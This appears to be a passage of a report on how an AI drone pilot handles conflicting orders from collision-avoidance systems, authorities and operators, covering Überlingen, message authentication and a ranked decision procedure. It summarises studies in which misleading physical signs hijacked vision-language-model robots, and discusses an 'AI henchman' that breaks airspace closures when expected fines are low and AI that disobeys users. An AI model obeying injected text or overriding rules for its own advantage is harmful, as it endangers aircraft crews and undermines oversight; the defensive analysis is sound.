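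The BFU found that the controller noticed the conflict too late and that the Tupolev's crew flew against the TCAS avoidance command. It also blamed the rules, because the instructions from ICAO, national authorities, the TCAS manufacturer and the airlines were incomplete and partly contradictory. The crew therefore had no single rule for which instruction took precedence. For years, the Swiss air traffic company had also tolerated the practice of leaving one controller to work alone on quiet nights.

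### The near-collision over Japan

Something very similar had happened in January 2001, when two Japan Airlines aircraft, a climbing Boeing 747 and a DC-10, came within 200 metres of each other. A controller told the 747 to descend. The 747's TCAS then commanded a climb, but the pilot kept descending, according to The Japan Times (2001). The DC-10's crew followed their own TCAS command to descend, so both aircraft descended. The encounter injured 88 passengers and 12 crew on the 747.

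According to SKYbrary, an aviation safety reference site, the 747's pilot followed the controller's instruction to descend because he could see the DC-10's vapour trail, judged that descending would resolve the conflict, and believed the controller had taken all the traffic into account. In fact the controller had given the wrong flight number. The news report *Panel concludes multiple errors caused near-miss of JAL planes* says that Japanese investigators named this error and the pilot's decision to follow the controller as two of the main causes.

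### Why the avoidance command comes first

Pilots must now follow an avoidance command, even against a controller's instruction. ICAO has adopted what was already American practice, according to Code7700, a website for professional pilots. EUROCONTROL, Europe's air traffic agency, was preparing similar advice when the aircraft collided at Überlingen. Its *ACAS Bulletin 1* (2002) describes seven encounters. In five, crews responded inadequately to avoidance commands and made the situation less safe. In one of those five, the controller had instructed the crew to do the opposite of the command. In the other two encounters, crews responded accurately and made the situation much safer.

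One reason for the rule is that TCAS usually has fresher information. It measures the other aircraft directly, while a controller works from a radar picture and has other flights to watch. At Überlingen, the controller told the Tupolev's crew that the other aircraft was ahead on their right, but it was on their left. TCAS can also be wrong. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for Advanced Air Mobility* (2026) reports that, according to FAA guidance, such systems sometimes issue false commands, and an aircraft can even briefly track itself as a threat.

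Crews also have very little time to respond. The Tupolev's crew had 36 seconds between the first avoidance command and the collision, and the controller took almost eight seconds to say the first instruction. BFU's *Investigation Report* (2004) warns that checking with the controller after a command could leave too little time to avoid the other aircraft. It concludes that the only allowable response is to obey the command at once and report the manoeuvre to the controller.

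The third reason is that the TCAS units on the two aircraft coordinate their maneuvers. When one selects a descent, it sends the other a message meaning "do not pass below", so the other selects a climb. If the selections conflict, the one from the aircraft with the lower identification number stands. This coordination works only if both crews follow their TCAS instructions. Riedel reports that, in simulations, two aircraft with TCAS that did not coordinate were more likely to collide than a pair in which only one had TCAS.

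### Whether those reasons hold for a small drone

A drone has even less time to react. An ASTM standard for small drones requires an alert by the time another aircraft comes within 2,000 feet (610 metres) horizontally and 250 feet vertically. A helicopter flying at 60 metres per second and a drone flying towards it at 20 would close that horizontal distance in under eight seconds. A controller's instruction relayed through the operator would probably arrive too late.

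The drone's information may be much worse than an airliner's. *Demonstrating ViSafe* (2025) points out that most avoidance software needs special sensors that are hard to fit on a small drone, and presents a camera-based alternative. A drone that relies on radio broadcasts will also miss an aircraft that isn't broadcasting. The controller may then have better information, for example about a helicopter behind a building.

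The drone should normally obey an avoidance command based on recent, consistent position data, even if the command contradicts the controller. Following a false command usually causes only a detour, while ignoring a real one could kill a helicopter's crew. If the data are old or contradictory, the drone still shouldn't ignore the command altogether, because a real helicopter can produce a poor signal too. The operator needs to have chosen a cautious response for such cases in advance.

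Small drones mostly can't coordinate avoidance maneuvers with crewed aircraft. RTCA, an American standards body, bars small drones that use its avoidance standard from carrying a transponder or broadcasting their position by ADS-B, so crewed aircraft can't detect them electronically and the drone alone has to keep clear. This makes a repeat of the Überlingen collision less likely, because a helicopter's collision-avoidance system won't issue a command that depends on what the drone does. But a helicopter pilot who suddenly sees the drone may still swerve into its escape path.

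To coordinate explicitly, two drones need a reliable radio link and a shared set of messages. Balachandran, Muñoz and Consiglio argue in *Implicitly Coordinated Detect and Avoid Capability for Safe Autonomous Operation* that these requirements could make small drones significantly more expensive, and they propose a method that doesn't require explicit coordination. Until drones share such a method, an AI pilot can't assume that the other drone will turn the opposite way.

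### How ACAS sXu chooses a manoeuvre

ACAS sXu is the small-drone version of ACAS X, the family of systems designed to succeed TCAS. MIT Lincoln Laboratory developed it with the FAA, the research organisation MITRE and Johns Hopkins University, according to R&D World's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System for Small Uncrewed Aircraft Systems*. Test flights had begun by 2018.

The system needs a receiver for ADS-B broadcasts. If some nearby aircraft may not be broadcasting, it also needs a sensor that can detect them without a broadcast, such as a radar or camera. A small drone may not be able to carry all this equipment or the computer to run it, so the standard allows any part of the system to be on the ground. The designer then has to plan for the radio link failing.

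From these inputs, the software estimates where each nearby aircraft is and how fast it is moving. It then looks up the best response in a table that the designers calculated in advance. They treat an encounter as a series of decisions under uncertainty, known as a Markov decision process, and work out the long-run cost of each situation:

J(s) = the lowest value, over all manoeuvres a, of c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × J(s′)

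Here *s* is the current situation, including the distance and relative speed of the two aircraft, and *c* is the immediate cost of choosing manoeuvre *a*, which is high for a near-collision and low for an unnecessary turn. *P* is the probability that the manoeuvre leads to a new situation *s′*, and the sum adds up the future costs of all possible outcomes. A turn that looks unnecessary now can still have the lowest total cost if waiting would probably lead to a near-collision.

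TCAS commands only climbs and descents, because its designers couldn't measure horizontal positions precisely enough. ACAS sXu also commands turns. *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories* (2022) says this is because ADS-B provides better position data and because drones may be unable to climb quickly enough.

*Including intent in detect-and-avoid systems for remotely piloted aircraft systems* (Stroeve and Kroon, 2025) reports that current standards for detect-and-avoid systems use the aircraft's positions and speeds but not their planned routes. The avoidance software therefore doesn't account for a controller's instruction to leave by the west, and may turn the drone east. The AI pilot has to remember the instruction and return to following it after the danger has passed.

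Returning to the route can create new danger. Stroeve, Villanueva-Cañizares and Dean (2024), in *The critical impact of remote pilot modelling in evaluation of detect-and-avoid systems*, studied ACAS Xu, the version for larger drones. They found cases of drones repeatedly turning back and forth without passing each other, and recommended adding guidance for returning to the mission without starting another conflict. A drone that has avoided a rescue helicopter also needs to check for new closures before it turns back, because its old route may now cross the helicopter's landing site.

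### What the flight tests found

In *Demonstration and Validation of Remote ID Detect and Avoid*, Bagnall, Kriz and colleagues tested a prototype for the FAA over six days in Virginia. The prototype located other drones through the identity broadcasts that American law requires of most drones, and chose manoeuvres with either ACAS sXu or NASA's DAIDALUS software. The team counted 36 of 51 encounters (71%) as successful, meaning that the drone made a reasonable avoidance manoeuvre in time.

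Most of the 15 failures had causes outside the avoidance logic. The team traced one main group to programming errors in the prototype, which it fixed early in the tests. Another came from faulty transmitters on the other drones. One didn't broadcast its heading, and another measured its altitude from the wrong reference level. Two altitude references can differ by tens of metres, which could hide a drone on a collision course, because the version of ACAS sXu used in the tests defines a near-collision as drones coming within 50 feet (15 metres) horizontally and 15 feet (4.6 metres) vertically.

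An operator can't tell from the 71% figure how much safer ACAS sXu would make a fleet. Standards bodies measure that with a *risk ratio*, the probability of a near-collision with the system divided by the probability without it. The tests combined two kinds of software and used only small drones meeting head-on, separated vertically by 50 feet for safety. They excluded crewed aircraft, which matter most in an airspace closure.

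The tests are more informative about automation. In one mode, the drone made the avoidance manoeuvre immediately and then returned to its course without waiting for anyone. In another, the pilot had five seconds to confirm the manoeuvre. Two drones approaching each other at 20 knots each (about 10 metres per second) cover 200 metres in less than ten seconds, so a five-second wait would use about half of that time.

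### The right to break a rule in an emergency

An avoidance command covers one kind of danger. The remote pilot's emergency power under Part 107 is broader, but it covers only what an in-flight emergency immediately requires. The FAA can ask for a written report afterwards.

These limits exclude most commercial pressure, such as a late parcel. A nearly flat battery can be an in-flight emergency, and it might justify landing inside a closure if the drone can't reach the edge, but it wouldn't justify finishing the delivery first. The power to deviate covers only the aviation rules in Part 107, so it doesn't automatically excuse a separate crime, such as interfering with firefighters.

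The regulation gives the power to deviate from the rules in an emergency to a person. Software can't hold a pilot's certificate or answer to the FAA, so an AI pilot that deviates is acting for the remote pilot or operator, who will have to justify what it did. It is less clear whether a pilot can exercise this power by approving the software's behaviour months in advance.

The best argument for letting software act without approval is that a person may be too slow to give it. People also make poor choices under pressure. The Tupolev's crew followed the wrong instruction even with five people in the cockpit. Software can also report sooner. If the Boeing had automatically reported its avoidance command within a second or two, the controller might not have repeated the order to the Tupolev.

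The case against letting drones deviate on their own judgement is that software may not recognise when a deviation is "necessary". It can mistake a faulty sensor for an emergency and repeat the mistake across a fleet. If each drone has one false emergency per 1,000 flying hours, forty drones flying ten hours a day would produce one every two and a half days on average, and some might happen near a helicopter. The company also writes the software, and could gradually widen its definition of an emergency to include flights that are merely late.

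A reasonable compromise is to let the AI pilot act alone only in emergencies that the operator has defined in measurable terms, such as a predicted collision or too little battery to reach a landing site. The regulator could review that list before flights begin. The AI pilot would then decide only whether one of those emergencies is happening. It should break no more rules than the danger requires, report the deviation immediately and obey ordinary instructions again once it is safe.

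### The collision near Los Angeles

On 9 January 2025, a man launched a drone from the top of a car park in Santa Monica to look at damage from the Palisades fire. He flew it at least 2.5 km and lost sight of it. The drone hit a Super Scooper firefighting plane and made a hole of about 3 by 6 inches (8 by 15 cm) in its left wing, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Culver City Man Agrees to Plead Guilty to Recklessly Crashing Drone* (2025). The two crew members landed safely.

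The FAA had closed airspace near the fires to drones, but accounts differ on whether the collision happened inside the closure. Hunterbrook placed the drone inside it. Moore's *DJI replaces geofences with advisories* reports that the aircraft's path that day appears to have stayed outside. HeliOps, a helicopter magazine, places the collision over the Pacific Ocean. Either way, the drone pilot had no right to be in the aircraft's way, because the law against interfering with firefighting applies even where the FAA has issued no closure.

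NBC Los Angeles' *Man agrees to plead guilty in drone collision with Super Scooper* (2025) reports that the pilot's lawyers blamed the drone's geofence, which they said had failed. That claim is hard to assess without the drone's flight data and stored boundary. If the collision happened outside the closure, even an accurate boundary would not have prevented it. An AI pilot in the same place would have needed to detect the aircraft and give way, whatever its map showed.

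The pilot pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour. A judge sentenced him to two weeks in prison, fined him $9,500 and ordered him to pay $147,000, according to Courthouse News' *LA County man gets two weeks over drone crash* (2025). The $147,000 covered repairs to the aircraft and the rent Los Angeles County paid for it during the four days it was out of service.

The collision also stopped every firefighting aircraft at the Palisades fire for about 30 minutes. When someone sights an unauthorised drone, even if it hits nothing, the fire manager must stop all flights supporting the firefighters, including medical evacuations, according to the US Forest Service article *Busy airspace* (Avitt, 2026). The service counted 218 drone sightings over active wildfires in 2025, 184 of them at the Palisades and Eaton fires.

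### When urgent medicine can justify entry

Suppose a drone is carrying a drug to a patient in an area closed to flights, and the patient may die without it. American emergency powers probably don't allow the drone to enter, because the emergency concerns a patient on the ground, not the flight. The operator has to ask permission. High priority in a traffic service may move other drones out of the way, but it doesn't open airspace that an authority has closed.

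The operator may know more than the authority about the patient, but much less about who else the flight could harm. At one point in the Palisades fire, nine helicopters and about ten airtankers were working in the same area. A medical drone that entered without permission could have forced all of them, and any air ambulance, to stop flying. The FAA can approve flights inside a closure, but it granted no waivers for drones during those fires because there were too many crewed aircraft, according to The Droning Company.

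Asking for permission makes more sense when the authority can fit the drone around the other flights. The authority might give the operator a three-minute gap before the helicopter arrives, or tell the drone to land at the edge and have an ambulance crew collect the drug. The operator is more likely to get a quick answer if it sends the drone's position, route and arrival time with its request.

A drone already inside the area when the closure is announced may be closer to the hospital than to the edge. If the hospital's landing pad is 20 seconds away and the edge is a minute away, landing at the hospital clears the airspace sooner and also delivers the drug. The operator should still tell the authority, because the rescue helicopter may be heading for the same hospital.

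If the operator can't reach the authority, the AI pilot should keep the drone outside the airspace. A manager might decide to send it in anyway and defend that decision in court, but the manager would need to know that no ambulance could deliver the drug in time and that no aircraft was using the airspace. A drone can't confirm by itself that the airspace is clear unless it can detect every helicopter.

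## Telling genuine instructions from false, outdated or contradictory ones

A precedence rule works only if the drone knows who issued each instruction. If anyone can send a message that looks like an airspace closure, a rule that puts authorities first lets anyone override the operator. A genuine message can also mislead a drone if it is out of date or the sender had no authority over that airspace.

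### Five checks on a message

The operator's software should check five things before the AI pilot acts on an instruction.

| Check | What the software compares | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The sender's credentials with a list of known authorities | A stranger sends a closure in the name of the police |
| Legal power | The sender's powers with the drone's location and type of flight | One city's police order a drone down in the next city |
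| Integrity | The message that arrived with the message the authority sent | Somebody has moved the boundary by a kilometre |
| Time of issue | The message's time and version number with the newest ones on file | A delayed closure arrives after the notice that cancelled it |
| Expiry | The end time with the current time | The closure ended ten minutes ago |

Legal power is the hardest of these to automate because it depends on local law. For each authority, the operator has to store the area it covers and the kinds of instruction it may give. In the United States, a police order to land is often based on state law, so the instructions police can give may change when a drone crosses a state border.

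The time checks also protect against someone deliberately resending an old instruction. Someone could record a genuine closure notice on Monday and resend it on Tuesday, and it would still pass the first three checks.

*Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI-driven robots, recommends attaching much the same details to everything a robot receives. It also recommends labeling each item with what it may influence, so that a weather report, for example, could change a drone's speed but not its destination.

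### Signatures and access tokens

Traffic services can use a *digital signature* to check both who sent a message and whether it has been altered. The sender keeps a secret number, the private key, and publishes a matching public key. The sender's software calculates the signature from the message and the private key, and anyone with the public key can verify it. If a single digit of an airspace closure's boundary changes in transit, verification fails. The receiver also needs proof that the public key belongs to the authority, which a trusted body provides by issuing a certificate.

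*UTM Key Site Operational Evaluation Industry Operator Consortium Meeting*, a 2023 FAA slide deck, proposes a separate signing certificate for each traffic service. It says that several demonstrations had validated the method and that usernames and passwords probably don't give enough protection.

An *access token* is a small signed file that shows what a traffic service has permission to do. An authorisation server issues the token after the service proves its identity, and the service attaches it to its requests. The token's *scope* lists the permitted actions, and its *audience* identifies the system that should accept it. In the interface for the ASTM standard, creating airspace closures and reading them require different scopes, so a delivery company's service can have a genuine token without having permission to close the airspace above a street.

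Miranda, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Security Testing Approach for InterUSS-based environments*, set up a working copy of an InterUSS-based system and wrote a guide to testing it. They recommend that receivers check a token's scope and audience as well as its signature, and that tokens expire quickly in case one leaks. The ASTM interface limits a token's lifetime to one hour. That still gives a thief plenty of time to enter a false closure, and checking the token wouldn't expose it, because a token shows only that its holder may create closures.

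The authority could reduce this risk by signing each closure itself. The drone could then verify the signature however many companies had relayed the message, and would detect if faulty delivery software had altered it. It would need an up-to-date list of the authorities' public keys that showed which ones had been cancelled after a theft.

Signatures also help after an accident. *Non-Repudiation for Drone-Related Data*, a NASA paper (Rios, Jung and Johnson, 2022), describes an operator who denies receiving another company's flight plan before a collision. The other company's log may show that it sent the plan, but ordinary logs are text files that are easy to fake. A signed message makes it hard for the sender to deny sending it, and a signed receipt would make it hard for an operator to deny receiving an airspace closure.

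An instruction can pass all five checks and still not be sensible. In 2001, a real Japanese controller with authority over the airspace used the wrong flight number in an instruction that would have passed them all.

### Police officers, radio calls and signs

A police officer in the street can't cryptographically sign an order to a drone. The AI pilot can't reliably tell a real police uniform from a costume, and on a flight beyond visual line of sight, nobody from the company is there to ask. The officer can use the drone's identity broadcast to find and contact the operator. The operator's staff can then confirm the order by calling the police control room on a number they already have, and send the drone a signed command. This might take several minutes, which is acceptable if the drone is annoying a crowd but not if a helicopter is about to land.

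Aviation voice radio has no authentication, so anyone with a suitable transmitter can imitate a controller. Pilots judge a call partly by whether it fits the traffic around them, and they can ask the caller to repeat it. Software that turns speech into commands could make some of these checks, but it might also misidentify a call sign and apply another aircraft's instruction to the drone. Unless the controller and operator have a digital channel, a person who can telephone the tower is better placed than software to judge voice instructions.

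Written signs are a newer source of false instructions. Some robots now use vision-language models, AI systems that interpret images and text together, and these can mistake a sign for an order. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tested misleading signs on systems for emergency drone landing, aerial object tracking and driving. The paper reports that the signs misled the landing system in up to 72.8% of simulated attempts, while the university's own account, UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* (2026), gives 68.1%. The signs also worked on a small robotic car in a real building.

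These rates don't predict how often a delivery drone would obey a random sign. The team designed the signs to mislead, some plain signs had no effect, and one of the models, GPT-4o, dates from 2024. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) studies a similar weakness and treats its own success rates as an upper bound, since a real camera system would misread some of the text. The studies do show that a drone shouldn't take orders through its camera.

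The operator can route authenticated instructions through a separate channel and use anything the camera reads only to describe the scene. A notice reading "landing pad closed" could then lead the AI pilot to ask its supervisor or choose another approved pad, but no notice on camera could cancel a closure or give the drone a new destination.

A drone should follow some instructions it cannot verify. If a firefighter waves it away from a landing site, for example, it should probably leave, even though the firefighter has no private key to sign the instruction with.

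### When to obey an unverified instruction

The operator can decide by comparing the cost of the two possible mistakes. Let *p* be the probability that the instruction is genuine, L₁ the loss from obeying a false one and L₂ the loss from ignoring a true one. Obeying has an expected loss of (1 − *p*) × L₁, and ignoring has an expected loss of *p* × L₂. Obeying is better when:

*p* > L₁ ÷ (L₁ + L₂)

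Suppose a caller who claims to be a fire officer tells one drone to leave a street. If the call is false and the drone leaves, the company loses a delivery and some battery charge, a loss of 5. If the call is true and the drone stays, it may obstruct a rescue, a loss of 100. The drone should leave if the probability that the call is true exceeds 5 ÷ 105, or about 4.8%, so it should leave even if nineteen out of twenty such calls are hoaxes.

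A hoaxer could then ground a whole fleet with one call. If the caller tells all forty drones to land, obeying the false order causes a loss of 40 × 5 = 200, plus any harm from drones that land on roads. The loss from ignoring a true order depends on how many of the drones are in the way.

| Unverified instruction | L₁ | L₂ | Obey if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| One drone must leave a street | 5 | 100 | 5% |
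| Forty drones must land, and one is in the way | 200 | 100 | 67% |
| Forty drones must land, and all are in the way | 200 | 4,000 | 5% |
| A closure has ended early | 100 | 5 | 95% |

A successful hoax may also encourage more. If it leads to two others, L₁ in the second row triples to 600 and the threshold rises to 86%.

The operator can treat drones differently depending on how close they are to the reported danger. Those nearby could leave at once, while the rest stay out of the area and wait for staff to call the authority back. Waiting is less disruptive than landing, so the operator needs less evidence to justify it.

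The last row shows why an unverified message should be able to make a drone more cautious but almost never less cautious. If the drone acts on a false report that a closure has ended, it may encounter the helicopter, whereas ignoring a true report only delays a parcel.

The losses in these examples are invented, and *p* is hard to estimate. Operators can improve their estimates by recording unverified calls and checking afterwards which were genuine. They should set the thresholds before flights begin, because an AI pilot that judged each message by how convincing it sounded would obey anyone who lied well enough.

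### When the drone loses its link

A drone that loses its control link can't receive new orders from anyone, so it follows a plan its operator set before take-off. It might wait briefly for the link to return, then fly home or to a prepared landing site. Inside Unmanned Systems reports that draft Part 108 would require operators to ensure robust communications coverage, particularly for handling lost links.

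Because the authority can't redirect the drone, it needs the drone to be predictable. American rules for crewed aircraft follow the same principle by setting the route and height for a pilot who loses radio contact in cloud, so that controllers can keep other aircraft clear. If an AI pilot takes a shorter way home than the planned route and nobody on the ground knows, nobody can move a helicopter out of its way. The AI pilot should keep to the plan unless it has to avoid a collision, the plan would take it into airspace it has already recorded as closed, or the drone can no longer complete the plan safely.

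An authority may also issue a closure while the drone is out of contact. The closure still applies, but the drone's planned route may go through it. If the drone loses contact 10 km from home and flies back at 20 metres per second without regaining it, it will be out of contact for 500 seconds. If sudden closures affect its route once in every ten-hour day on average, the chance of one in that time is about 1.4%.

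That is a small risk for one drone, but drones often lose their links at the same time. A mobile network failure could cut off all forty, and the wildfire or earthquake that the rescue helicopters are responding to may also have damaged the network. The operator could fit each drone with a second receiver that uses a different network and receives only airspace closures.

When a closure appears, the operator should immediately tell the authority where and when the drone will fly, for example, "It will cross the northern edge at 60 metres between 10:06 and 10:08." A helicopter crew can then wait two minutes or approach from the south.

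Reconnecting after a lost link is risky because old messages may arrive all at once. For example, the drone could receive a delivery order sent before the airspace closed. It should first request all current restrictions, then discard expired orders and check the rest against those restrictions.

### When authorities disagree

Two instructions can pass all five checks and still contradict each other. The newer one doesn't automatically prevail, because one authority usually can't cancel another's instruction. Suppose a fire chief asks a survey drone to keep mapping a wildfire after the FAA has closed the airspace to the drone. The chief's request is genuine, but only the FAA can approve the flight. The drone should leave while the operator asks for that approval.

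Neither of two American cases in early 2026 clearly gave drone operators contradictory orders, though both look like conflicts between authorities. On 16 January, the FAA banned drones within 3,000 feet horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically of vehicles belonging to the Department of Homeland Security and certain other federal departments. The ban was nationwide and was due to last until 29 October 2027, according to the digital rights group EFF.

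Operators couldn't find out where the vehicles were. Some were unmarked cars used by immigration officers, as the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press pointed out when it challenged the ban in court for a photojournalist. The closed airspace around each car covered about 2.6 square kilometres, moved with the car and appeared on no map. Even if an AI pilot had verified that the notice was genuine, it would have had no way to obey it.

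On 15 April, the FAA replaced the ban with advice to avoid flying near such vehicles, but gave no distances. The new notice warned that the departments could still seize or destroy a drone they considered a credible threat. The FAA said it had made the change in response to user feedback and declined to say whether the court case had influenced it, according to DroneLife (2026). DroneXL (2026) reported that Homeland Security had delayed the new notice, but that claim comes from one industry advocate.

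For a time that day, the FAA's public map still showed the old ban while its notice search showed the new advice. Software that compared issue times would have identified the current notice, because the new one stated which notice it replaced. Until the software had done this, the operator could safely have treated the ban as still in force.

In El Paso, Texas, the disagreement was between federal agencies. Late on 10 February, the FAA closed the airspace within 10 nautical miles (18.5 km) of the city's aviation radio beacon, from the ground to 18,000 feet. It announced a ten-day closure but lifted it after about eight hours (DroneXL, 2026).

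Accounts of what caused the El Paso airspace closure differ. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy attributed it to a drone that a Mexican drug cartel flew across the border, according to OPB's *The airspace around El Paso is open again* (2026). Lee and Boak (2026) reported in *Pentagon-FAA dispute over lasers to thwart cartel drones led to airspace closure* that unnamed sources told the Associated Press it stemmed from the Pentagon's plans to test an anti-drone laser. Two anonymous sources told The Texas Tribune (2026) that the Pentagon had let the border agency use the laser, which led the FAA to close the airspace. DW adds that the FAA and the military had planned to discuss the system on 20 February.

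The closure and its early end are well established, but accounts of the dispute behind it come largely from anonymous sources. A drone operator in El Paso didn't need to know who was right, because the FAA had authority over the airspace and had closed it to drones without its permission. The early reopening mattered more in practice, because a drone that stored the original end time and missed the cancellation would have avoided the city's airspace for more than nine days after it reopened.

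Operators can settle some disagreements in advance by asking the authorities in each area who leads in an emergency and recording the answer in the manual. If two authorities still give incompatible orders during a flight, the operator should put them in touch and tell both what the drone is doing. Until they agree, the AI pilot should choose the action that puts the fewest people at risk, even if that means obeying the authority that called second.

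## A decision procedure for conflicting orders

When two genuine instructions conflict, the AI pilot still has to choose one. Researchers have argued for putting the law first, for putting immediate safety first, and for letting the user decide and take responsibility for the result. An operator can draw on all three, but its software needs to apply the same ranking every time.

### Authority first

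*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI agents should serve the people they work for but refuse to break the law for them. Human agents such as employees already have to follow lawful instructions, but they have no duty to follow unlawful ones and are personally liable for unlawful acts even if their employer ordered them. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) also recommends training AI agents to be loyal except where an action would break the law.

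O'Keefe and colleagues warn of an "AI henchman" that obeys the law only when doing so is advantageous. Such an AI flying a delivery drone would weigh the expected fine for violating an airspace closure against the value of the delivery. If entering closed airspace carried a $1,000 fine and a 1% chance of detection, the expected cost would be $10, and the drone would enter for any delivery worth more than that.

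The article is mainly about agents that work through computers, and it presents the case as strongest for governments. It doesn't call for perfect obedience to every law. The argument still suits drones well, because an airspace closure has a boundary and a start time, which makes it much easier for software to follow than a duty to behave reasonably.

But the authority can be mistaken or ask for something the drone cannot do. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) adds that laws written for people may be inadequate where AI systems act much faster or at a much larger scale. A controller can work around one pilot who breaks a rule in an emergency, but probably not around forty drones breaking it in the same second.

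### Immediate safety first

A guide dog that sees a car coming will refuse its handler's order to walk forward. Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, wants AI systems to have the same ability. The Überlingen collision is a good argument for it, since the Tupolev's crew would probably have survived if they had disobeyed the controller.

Mirsky describes a five-step model. The machine keeps a standing goal, such as the handler's safety. It works out what the handler wants now, infers how the handler plans to achieve it, and checks that plan against both goals. If it finds a conflict, it proposes an alternative, asks a question or, if necessary, overrides the order.

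Checking the whole plan gives a drone earlier warning of a conflict than checking each order separately. The next leg of a delivery may be harmless even though a later leg enters airspace that closes in ten minutes. A drone that checks only the next leg won't detect the conflict until it reaches the boundary of that airspace.

The weakness of this position is that anyone who can convince a drone that obedience is dangerous can make it disobey. Mirsky acknowledges that people could exploit the ability to disobey and advises starting in fully cooperative settings with clearly defined limits. Shared airspace is not fully cooperative, which is another reason to let a drone disobey only in measurable emergencies that its operator has listed in advance.

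### Operator first, with liability afterwards

*Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) makes the best case for letting the user decide. Machines are tools that extend people's will, and machines make mistakes, so if a machine refuses an order because it is illegal, the user should be able to insist, provided they understand which rule they are breaking and accept liability. In one example, a robot taxi refuses to make an illegal U-turn, and a passenger who needs to reach a hospital forces it to turn.

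Lawyers disagree about whether liability would restrain companies enough. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that some participants thought liability could give private companies adequate incentives. Others pointed out that insurers would pay many of the claims, and that insurance doesn't seem to have improved companies' cybersecurity much.

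Even by Slavkovik and colleagues' own reasoning, the operator should not be able to overrule most airspace closures. They would not let a user override a refusal that protects other people, because those people can't consent to the risk. The crew of a rescue helicopter are in that position. Unlike the taxi passenger, who shares the danger of the U-turn, a drone's operator is in an office.

Following the operator over the airspace authority makes more sense when a closure no longer protects anyone, for instance because a helicopter has left and nobody has updated the notice. The operator may know this, but it could also be wrong, and a call to the authority would settle the question, though the parcel would be late.

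### A ranking of five rules

A workable ranking puts safety first, the authority second and the delivery last:

1. Avoid harm to people.
2. Follow valid instructions from an authority.
3. Keep to the plan coordinated with other operators.
4. Respect the operator's safety limits.
5. Complete the task.

The harm rule should count only harm that the drone's own flight might cause, by hitting someone, falling or obstructing a rescue. If it also counted harm that a delivery might prevent, any company carrying medicine could put its own judgement above the controller's.

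The operator's instructions appear twice in the ranking because its safety limits deserve more weight than its commercial interest. If the operator's manual sets a ceiling of 45 metres, a dispatcher shouldn't be able to raise it to save a minute. The coordinated plan ranks above these limits because other companies rely on it. This order is debatable, and an operator could reasonably rank some of its own limits, such as the battery reserve, above the plan.

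| Rule | What the software measures | Who may overrule a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid harm | Estimated chance that the flight seriously injures someone | Nobody, though new evidence can change the estimate |
| Follow the authority | Seconds inside a closure, or distance from an instructed position | The authority that gave the instruction |
| Keep the plan | Seconds outside the reserved airspace | The operator, once it has coordinated a new plan |
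| Respect limits | Battery used below the reserve, or metres above the ceiling | A named supervisor, on the record |
| Complete the task | Minutes late, or no delivery | Any supervisor |

Under this procedure, the operator can overrule only the rules that protect its own interests, or a plan it has renegotiated with the other operators. By contrast, Slavkovik and colleagues' scheme lets the user overrule a refusal on legal grounds.

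### The procedure

The AI pilot can apply the ranking in nine steps:

1. Check who sent the instruction and whether it is still in force. If the sender is unverified, use the thresholds in the operator's manual.
2. Follow any collision-avoidance command at once, and restart the procedure when the danger has passed.
3. List the flights that the drone can physically make. Include every *fallback action*, meaning a prepared safe action such as holding position, leaving by a particular exit, returning or landing at a particular site.
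4. Find the flight with the lowest risk of harm. Remove every flight whose risk exceeds it by more than a set tolerance.
5. Compare the remaining flights in the same way on the authority's instructions, then the coordinated plan, then the operator's limits, then the task.
6. If an answer from the authority or the operator could change the result and could arrive in time, ask. Meanwhile, choose a remaining flight that keeps other choices open.
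7. Fly the best remaining option. If it carries out part of an order, do that part. If it carries out none of it, refuse the order.
8. Tell the operator, and any authority affected, what the drone is doing, which instruction it is not following and why.
9. Repeat when a new message arrives, or when the drone's battery, position or surroundings change enough to matter.

The time a drone has to ask depends on how far it must fly to leave. Suppose a closure starts in 90 seconds and the drone flies at 20 metres per second. If it is 600 metres inside the edge, it needs 30 seconds to leave, so it can wait up to a minute for an answer. If it is 1,600 metres inside, it needs 80 seconds, so it should start leaving and ask on the way.

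A refusal should give the supervisor enough information to respond. For example, the message could say, "The address is inside a closure until 10:40. The drone will wait north of the boundary and can deliver at 10:42 or return now." "Order rejected" alone would be almost useless. Slavkovik and colleagues want every refusal to include its reasons, so that the user can judge whether the machine is right and whether anyone may overrule it. *Generating Justifications for Norm-Related Agent Decisions* (2019) describes a simulated shopping robot that can list its rules and answer questions about which ones it broke. An operator could keep a similar record of the drone's rules and any it broke on each flight.

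China's human-override rule limits step 7, because the AI pilot there could warn the remote pilot about an unlawful order but not resist it.

### How a rulebook compares two flights

In steps 4 and 5, the software has to compare flights that break different rules by different amounts. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes a method for this, developed for self-driving cars at the company nuTonomy.

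A *rulebook* is a set of rules with an order of priority. Each rule *r* gives every possible outcome *x* a score *r*(*x*), which is zero for full compliance and higher for worse violations. Outcome *x* is at least as good as outcome *y* if, for every rule that *x* breaks more badly than *y*, there is a higher-ranked rule that *x* breaks less badly.

When every rule has its own place in the order, the comparison works like alphabetical order. Suppose a drone's customer lives inside a closure. Delivering and then leaving would keep the drone in closed airspace for 25 seconds. Leaving now would take it outside its coordinated plan for 30 seconds and lose the delivery. In the order of the five rules, the scores are:

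- deliver, then leave: (0, 25, 0, 0, 0)
- leave now: (0, 0, 30, 0, 1)

The first difference is in the second number, where leaving now scores lower, so the drone leaves. The software doesn't compare the later numbers.

Scoring the size of a violation matters when the drone can't avoid one. If the closure rule recorded only "broken" or "not broken", a drone that couldn't leave in time would score the same after ten seconds inside the closed area as after ten minutes, so the score wouldn't favor leaving sooner. Censi and colleagues make the same point about speed limits and suggest counting how long a car exceeds the limit. They also treat every situation as having a solution, because a moving vehicle has to do something even when every option is bad.

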